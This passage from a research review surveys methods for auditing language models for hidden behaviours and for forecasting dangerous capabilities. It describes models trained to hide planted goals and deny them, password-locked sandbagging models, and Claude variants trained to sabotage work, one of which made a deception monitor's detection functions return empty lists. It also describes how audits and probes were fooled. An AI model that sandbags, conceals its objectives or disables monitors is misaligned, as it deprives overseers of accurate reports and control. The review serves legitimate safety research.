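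But the test wasn't blind, because Dietz and colleagues knew what the fault was when they chose their training examples. They also tried two to four wordings of the request for a review and reported the best one. One version of the method learned from 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including the exploitation of flawed rewards, and its accuracy hardly depended on the wording. Another learned from only seven kinds, none related to reward exploitation. It reached the same overall accuracy of 96.0%, but for versions trained this way the wording could change accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. So the first version may have benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the fault, and the second from the choice of wording. Neither effect looks large enough to explain a jump from zero to 96%.

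Sorting answers into good and bad is also easier than naming a hidden objective. Dietz and colleagues came closer to the original task when they switched on the honest character in an empty conversation and asked it about itself. In many cases the replies acknowledged the biases and listed some of them. To find out how useful this is in an audit, investigators would have to try it on models whose faults they don't know, including some with no faults.

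### Fifty-six models and an agent that investigates them

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that results wouldn't depend on a single model. It covers 14 behaviours. One model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third becomes peppier as a conversation goes on.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess to the behaviour, also in two ways. The milder method trains the model on conversations in which it doesn't confess, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger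 method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It can chat with the model it is investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also gets one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The investigator audits each model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

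| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion | about 35% |
| Chat and text completion with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages written by the suspect, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings of answers, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
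| Chat and a version of the suspect steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

(In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put the rate for chat alone at about 37%.)

These averages combine obvious behaviours with others that the agent almost never found. The agent with chat alone found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, which show up in ordinary answers. If it found those three about as often, the four behaviours account for roughly 27 of the 35.5 percentage points in its average, and its success rate on the other ten was about 12%.

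Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier, because someone who had never seen the model could list flattery, self-promotion and excessive agreement and be right about three of the 14 behaviours. Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

The best tool, text completion with automatic prompts, got much of its lead from models trained on documents. It succeeded in more than 80% of audits of these models, perhaps because they had learned their behaviour from similar plain text. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

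Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, which cover six of the behaviours, so successes on the other eight behaviours are closer to prospective detection. On one of the models used for tuning, which opposes AI regulation, an SAE raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The tuning did not include the behaviour of praising Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write user messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treats people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

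AuditBench's list of 14 hidden behaviours is public, so anyone developing a later method can read it first. Split Personality Training has the same problem. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a suspect model with a reference model. On AuditBench, one of its methods improves greatly on earlier results for the models trained on documents but stays near the baseline for those trained on conversations. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes models report what they have learned, and also tests it on AuditBench.

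### Evidence that helps only those who know the answer

Running a full audit for every change to a tool is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also scored tools without an investigator. In one of these tests, which is a form of retrospective detection, a language model is given a single output from a tool and a description of the true behaviour. It classifies the output as strong evidence if it either reveals the behaviour or points to the right area. To correct for hindsight, the researchers instruct the model to reject anything too vague or too subtle for an auditor to notice.

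Tools that do well on such tests often fail to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This gap is the most direct measurement so far of how retrospective and prospective detection differ, because the tools and models are the same and the main change is that the agent doesn't have the answer. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the agent also has to decide when to use a tool, and some tools ran on different prompts in the two tests.

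Part of the gap arises because agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the first words of the answer from the model under investigation, they often chose words it would probably have produced anyway. Having another model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time largely solved this problem, raising the success rate for text completion from about 35% to 58%.

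Noisy tools can also distract an agent from a search that would have worked. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its summaries asked the suspect about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but their success on animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

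The remaining cause, and the one most related to hindsight, is that agents sometimes saw the evidence but couldn't work out which behaviour it pointed to. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the listed tests. The SAE returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Anyone who knew the answer would recognise the connection at once, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. For the model that becomes more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the change explicitly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

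The gap may be much smaller when the evidence is a plain statement of the behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained ordinary Llama models to imitate how 14 of AuditBench's models answer everyday requests. The imitators learned the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. When pressed directly, they confessed in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the models they imitated. A judge who knew the behaviour counted these confessions.

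The researchers then gave three random answers to an auditor who didn't know the behaviour. It named at least the right topic in 78% of draws for the imitators and 38% for the originals. If a share p of answers are confessions, the chance that three answers include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)³

or about 96% for the imitators and 53% for the originals. Because confession rates vary between behaviours, the true averages must be somewhat lower. The blind auditor therefore did nearly as well as one could expect from somebody who recognises most confessions on sight.

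But a confession isn't always true. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained an imitator on a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, it almost never produced a matching confession. But when pressed to name a goal, it often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, and these invented goals matched two of the behaviours in up to 16.5% of answers. An auditor who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is therefore has to check a confession against what the model does.

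### Models that hide what they can do

In AuditBench, the agent can assume that there is something to find. The UK's AI Security Institute instead made its blue team work out which models were sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than they could. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities might be released with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the red team made two models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The password restores their performance, which proves that they still have the ability. Cedar imitates a much smaller model on many kinds of task, while Oak does so only on hacking exercises. Oak's password is the indentation of the text that describes its tools. It shows its full ability when that text is indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

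The red team also made three harmless models that look suspicious. Baobab overuses double negatives, as Oak does. Maple sometimes switches between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasons. Yew is a small model with extra layers that do nothing, so it performs worse than its apparent size suggests.

The blue team had 160 working hours to examine the models without training them, followed by another 80 hours in which it could train them too. It had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging:

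| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", though it may have exaggerated its confidence because the rules required at least 90% for a guilty model. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but changed its correct answer on Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, so two is no better than guessing. The game shows how such an audit can fail, but five models and one team are too few to show how often.

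Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to make the same mistakes as a real weaker model. The team's automated reader also found "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, which was harmless. Prompting misled the team most. They tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, and treated sudden improvement as suspicious, but harmless models improved as much as sandbagging ones.

Deception probes did better. Their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. But the team had no labelled examples of Cedar's sandbagging to check the probes against. The red team had also given Baobab and Oak their double negatives partly because it expected these to set off probes, and they did. Maple's scores looked high too, but this turned out to be an effect of the small set of ordinary chats the team had used for comparison. The alarm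 on Cedar was correct, but it came among several false alarms, and the team decided not to rely on it.

Training was the most useful method. The team trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much it improved on the whole test. Cedar improved strongly on every kind of task the team tried. Training on tasks that involve tools would have exposed Oak too, by raising its score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to do this. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no change in its hacking, and lowered its estimate, so it lost the only answer it had got right in the first phase.

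Training on a single example restored the hidden ability in every case Taylor and colleagues examined, including those they tried after the game. But a gain from this training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Harmless Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the small reference model gained as much on a set of reasoning tasks. Oak's gain was also far larger than the 13 points that its password unlocks, so most of it was unrelated to sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not mind, because training reveals the ability either way. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that it also matters whether a model was sandbagging, since that could be a sign of other deception.

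After the game, when the researchers already knew the answers, they tried more methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the two models with the hidden behaviour, some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusals, which looks suspicious. The researchers then ran the same analysis on the ordinary Llama model from which both had been made. Its most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it hadn't refused anything. A team that didn't know the answers could easily have taken this as evidence of a hidden behaviour. Taylor and colleagues kept these later results separate and warn that they are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

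### Saboteurs that left traces

A game of the same size had the opposite result in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

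He identified all five correctly, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flip. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one. The evidence was often blatant. For example, when one sabotaging model was asked to repair a program that watches for deception by AI models, its supposed fix made two of the program's detection functions return empty lists.

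The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteur models. For the other two, it almost always noted the sabotage when summarising single conversations, but it didn't identify either model as a saboteur in its overall reports. Their average scores didn't reveal them either, because even the harmless versions misbehaved in various ways more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. The researcher found these two by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

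In both games, the investigators were told what kind of fault to look for, so that doesn't explain the different results. The saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest model would do, and nobody had trained them to hide it, so one conversation was enough to identify them. Cedar never did anything that a weaker model wouldn't. Treutlein and colleagues expect their own audit to have much more trouble with sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, because an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which their automated agents don't yet do well.

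### Two models, one of them faulty

In a simpler game, the blue team receives two models and knows that exactly one has been tampered with. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds for *Who's the Evil Twin?* and gave out hints during play, which shows roughly how much the blue team needed to be told.

| What was wrong with one of the two | What the blue team found | Hint used |
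|---|---|---|
| Image classifier calls any picture with a small red triangle a truck | The faulty model in 82% of pairs, or 100% with a hint | That trucks were too common in the training data |
| Image classifier is easier to fool than its twin | The faulty model in every case | None |
| Chatbot has secret instructions and private data about the user | The full instructions | None |
| Chatbot invents cures for incurable diseases | Unusually happy endings in stories about cancer, but not the fault itself | To ask for such stories |
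| Chatbot promotes the detergent brand Tide | The promotion | The context in which it happens |
| Chatbot has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | The missing knowledge | A strong one |

The perfect scores came from the image rounds. The successful method changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, then measures how badly each model performs. It picked out the faulty model but never recovered the red triangle, so a user would know which model to reject but not why. In the second round, the red team had defined the fault as weakness against this kind of attack, so the method was bound to work.

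Other methods looked better than they were. One based on which pixels influence the answer chose correctly in 11 of 15 pairs, but random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. Another chose correctly in 9 of 15, which guessing would match or beat about 30% of the time.

With language models, the blue team succeeded without a hint only in the round with secret instructions. It got the chatbot to write in what looked like a private notepad, and the chatbot copied out its instructions. In the round with invented cures, the faulty model also had extra layers that its twin lacked, and this accidentally identified it. To find the missing Harry Potter knowledge, the team compared how well the two models predicted book titles, a test nobody would think to run without already suspecting that knowledge of some books was missing.

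### Are planted faults too easy or too hard?

All these games use planted faults, and a common objection is that such faults are artificially easy to find. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged gradually from ordinary training. Similarly, a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model that sandbags for a reason and resists attempts to stop it.

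In AuditBench, the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which training method, if either, produces something like a natural fault, so nobody can say which rate to expect in a real audit.

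Some planted faults may also rarely show up in a model's answers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama one behind the main results. To pass criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model did. Only seven passed. Failing to find a behaviour that a model rarely shows is weak evidence about the auditor's ability. Llama also has faults of its own, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them.

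In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Cedar's makers trained it to imitate a weaker model directly, so it never had to reason about when or how to hide its ability. A model that started sandbagging on its own would probably have to reason about it, and investigators could read that reasoning. In a practice round before the main game, the institute's blue team did much better against simpler models. One of these had been trained on examples written under instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. With most accidental faults, there is also no red team to train the model to deny the fault, choose the tests on which it is least visible, or build harmless models to confuse the investigators.

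How much each of these considerations matters depends on the fault. An accidental habit that the model doesn't try to conceal is probably easier to find than Cedar's sandbagging, if somebody tests the situations in which it appears. A developer who wants to fool outside evaluators could do exactly what the institute's red team did, so the game is realistic for that case and the result is bad news. The hardest case is a capable model that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. No game has tested investigators against such a model because, as Prasanna and colleagues point out, no existing test model reliably evades audits this way.

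## Can a dangerous ability be forecast before it appears?

Someone who wants to know whether next year's model will be able to plan a cyberattack can only extrapolate from the results of smaller or older models. They can't question the model itself, as the blue team can in an auditing game.

A curve drawn through past results will usually fit, because whoever draws it can choose the measure, the starting date and the shape after seeing the points. A forecast is prospective only if somebody fixed it before the result came in. Many published "predictions" of AI abilities don't meet that standard, because the researchers already know how the larger models did when they leave them out of the fit.

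### Why loss is easier to predict than ability

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls as developers spend more computing power C on training, and it follows a regular curve known as a scaling law:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

Here c is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, and a and b determine how fast the rest shrinks. Suppose c is 1.70, and three small training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The part above c falls by one fifth each time, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. The next run should therefore reach 1.70 + 0.51 = 2.21, and a developer can calculate this before paying for that run.

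Abilities are much less predictable than loss, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text. An ability might depend on only one token in 100,000. If scaling up a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%, the model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, but its loss falls by only ln(90)/100,000, or about 0.00005, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

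The training stages after this first one also affect test results, as do a test's prompts and scoring rules. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that scaling laws for tasks have the same difficulties as scaling laws for loss, plus some of their own. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, and on others it falls before it rises. The same paper cites a more hopeful finding from 2025: models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as their training data is the same. A developer who changes the data between models can't count on this.

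### How a smooth rise becomes a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If its chance of success at each step is x, regardless of what happened at the others, it completes the task with probability x²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a multi-step task, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 80% hardly changes the result, but raising it from 90% to 99% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Somebody who measured only whole tasks would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a sudden jump.

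A small test makes the leap look even sharper. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would fail all 100 attempts about 92% of the time, so the tester would probably conclude that it lacked the ability. The tester would need about 3,750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Measuring each step separately gives earlier warning, but a small error in the per-step estimate can still cause a large error in the forecast. If a developer predicts 95% success per step on a 20-step task and is off by up to two points, the success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The calculation also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which isn't exactly true of real agents. They can notice a mistake and go back, which helps them, or misunderstand the task and fail every step.

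### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

This arithmetic was central to an argument that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Examples included multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation. This was alarming for anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because a harmful model might follow a series of harmless ones without warning.

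Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that scores such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly right answer, jump sharply while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives the example of a metric like xⁿ, which seems to change suddenly if researchers test only a few model sizes. The table above uses n = 20.

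The reply has its own weakness, which *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) explains with multiple-choice questions. As a model learns what an answer looks like, it can give every option more probability, so the right option's probability rises even though the model still can't tell it from the others. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, is smooth but can mislead in a similar way. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average penalty of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% gets half that, 0.75, even though neither model can tell which option is right.

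The paper still finds a tipping point, once loss falls below a certain level, on measures that do track whether a model can pick the right option. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that some jumps remain, and lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where changing the metric doesn't make performance predictable.

Both sides seem partly right, since many jumps come from the scoring and some probably don't. But the dispute matters less for forecasting than it first appears, because Schaeffer and colleagues worked retrospectively, finding smooth measures for tasks on which other people had already seen a jump. A forecaster has to pick the measure while every model still scores zero. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters for safety, because a 20-step attack that goes wrong at step 19 still fails.

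### Forecasts of abilities

OpenAI made one well-known forecast of this kind in advance. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company registered predictions of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and assumed that

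average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

which, like the per-step measure above, changes smoothly even while the pass rate is low. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group it chose to show and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This is real prospective evidence, but the forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI could fit the curve only with smaller models that sometimes succeeded, so the method predicts how fast an existing ability will improve. Forecasting a new dangerous ability is more like forecasting performance on the 15 excluded problems.

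Ruan and colleagues (2024) forecast abilities without training any models. They reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying measures of general ability, then fitted a curve to the weaker models and checked it against the stronger ones. These "observational" scaling laws worked well even for some abilities that had looked emergent, and anyone can use them with little compute. They assume that benchmark scores will relate to the next model's abilities as they did for earlier models, which may not hold if a developer has deliberately taught the model a new skill.

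Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address the hard case of predicting whether the next model will beat chance on a task when no available model does. They finetune small models on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They vary the number of examples to measure how far finetuning shifts the point at which the ability appears, and then estimate where that point would be without finetuning.

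They tested this on four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, exam questions, common sense and grammar. In some cases they could accurately predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability, though that is a short range for a forecast. They chose these benchmarks because larger public models had already shown the jump, so they knew beforehand that it would occur. Using the method for a dangerous ability would mean collecting examples of the dangerous task and training models to do it.

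Forecasts of task performance have a poor record more broadly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend, after the usual transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the remaining 61% may follow a more complicated curve, but a forecaster would have to know which curve beforehand to extrapolate it.

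### Behaviours too rare for the test

A model may already be capable of something harmful but do it so rarely that no test catches it. A developer might try 1,000 prompts before release, while users will send millions afterward. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere estimate which behaviors will appear across those millions of prompts.

Their method uses the fact that a model assigns some probability p to a bad output even when it doesn't produce it. They measure p for every test prompt, convert it to the score

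ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given ψ should fall roughly along a straight line. The researchers extend that line beyond their sample.

A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose −ln p shrinks to a third each time the tester looks at prompts that are ten times rarer. Each p is then the cube root of the one before:

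| Share of prompts | These prompts have at least this chance of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% |

A tester with 1,000 prompts might never see a bad output, but could fill in the first rows from the probabilities and calculate the last. If a share q of prompts is above the danger level, the chance that at least one of n prompts will be is

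1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

which is how *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the risk from prompts nobody has tried yet. With q at 1 in 10,000, it is about 10% for 1,000 prompts and practically certain for 100,000.

The Anthropic forecasts predicted the frequency of behaviours that never appeared in the test sample, in all the settings the researchers tried. A log-normal distribution, the more familiar choice of curve, underestimated the extreme prompts only moderately, but that error made its estimates of how often a behaviour would occur far too low. The researchers scored these forecasts on informative keywords because the probability of any complete harmful answer is usually tiny.

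Of the methods here, this one comes closest to giving developers a usable number. But testers have to specify the bad output before they can measure its probability, and the estimate holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as the testers did. An attacker searching for the worst prompt will find it much sooner than ordinary users would by accident.

### Signs inside the network

If the change inside a network is gradual, researchers might see an ability forming before it affects any test score. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that moves smoothly while behaviour stays flat, to 2022 research on networks learning a simple logical task. The best example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. Long afterwards, with no change in the training, it suddenly starts to get the new ones right.

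Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart networks that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. The networks had found a way to treat numbers as rotations. To add a and b on a clock with P hours, they used identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

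for a few frequencies w = 2πk/P, and chose the answer whose angle matched best.

Knowing this, the researchers went back to saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They tested each copy with only the important frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The circuit for rotation had been growing steadily during the long period when test scores didn't change. The scores jumped only near the end, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

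There was a warning sign, but nobody could have read it at the time, because the measures depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, researchers still typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone who has analysed one such network could watch for the same structure in the next, which would give early warning of a known mechanism.

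A theory of grokking gave better forecasts. It explains the delay as a competition between a circuit that memorises the examples and one that learns the general rule. Training favours small weights, and memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas the general rule needs the same weights for any number of examples. From this, Varma and colleagues (2023) predicted two effects. A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples ("ungrokking"), and a network trained on close to the critical number of examples should generalise only partly ("semi-grokking"). The review reports that experiments confirmed both.

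An overseer would want to predict unseen behaviour in this way, from an account of the mechanism. But these networks are tiny and do only one kind of arithmetic, and the theory started from a jump that people had already observed.

### METR's time-horizon trend

For large models, the most watched forecast is a straight line on a chart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long its test tasks take human experts and fits a curve for each model:

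P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It refers to the length of the tasks, which are mostly in software, and not to how long the model works. It also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

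METR's original analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added longer tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The forecast for a year later is 18 hours with the 196-day doubling time and 35 hours with the 131-day one.

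In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the faster trend's forecast was close and the slower trend's was half the actual value. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it hasn't yet.

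People who follow the subject closely also had trouble forecasting. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and the researcher replaced the forecast with a guess of over 100 hours in a Planned Obsolescence post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A working week is at the top of the January range and well short of the February guess, so the correction may prove too large.

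Scoring any of these forecasts precisely is hard because the measurements became unreliable before the year ended. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and it later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Most human times in the November suite are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3.

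Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

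The trend is also little guide to work that no program can check. In its November tests, METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, and none was good enough, although Faisal reports that one model had reached "borderline above the bar". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the real ones. This doesn't refute the trend, because METR had already said that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work. But a forecaster can extrapolate the trend correctly and still be badly wrong about what a model can do in an office or in a real attack.

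### Forecasts that events overtook

*Think Fast* measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for oversight because monitors rely on reading that reasoning. Its forecast seems to have been too low. Using data up to April 2026, its median prediction was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes.

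But the estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra got almost everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the fitted curve was not very informative. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that there was no good reason to assume total failure. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered gives 9 minutes, which is still above the figure forecast for 2028, but the median of the estimates from individual benchmarks that are still usable is only 2 to 3 minutes. Astra clearly improved a lot, with an average score 19.5 percentage points above GPT-5.5's, but the size of the improvement in minutes is unknown.

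When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. A developer who took the 5% score to mean there was plenty of time to prepare safeguards for models that could do such work would have had about a year. The tier can't help with the next forecast because models have almost no room left to improve on it.

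The AI Futures Project has the most thoroughly scored forecasting record. Its scenario *AI 2027* made detailed predictions for 2025 to 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The predictions were somewhat too fast, but they held up well for a scenario that many readers had thought extreme.

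In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. On 5 November, METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

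All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. When forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they may be reacting too slowly to evidence, though a few revisions in one year are weak evidence of this.

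The acceleration that upset the August forecast is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the estimate consistent with what the companies have been saying, but allows that it could be wrong. Outside readers can't check the estimate, and the outcome of the forecast for 2027 is not yet known.

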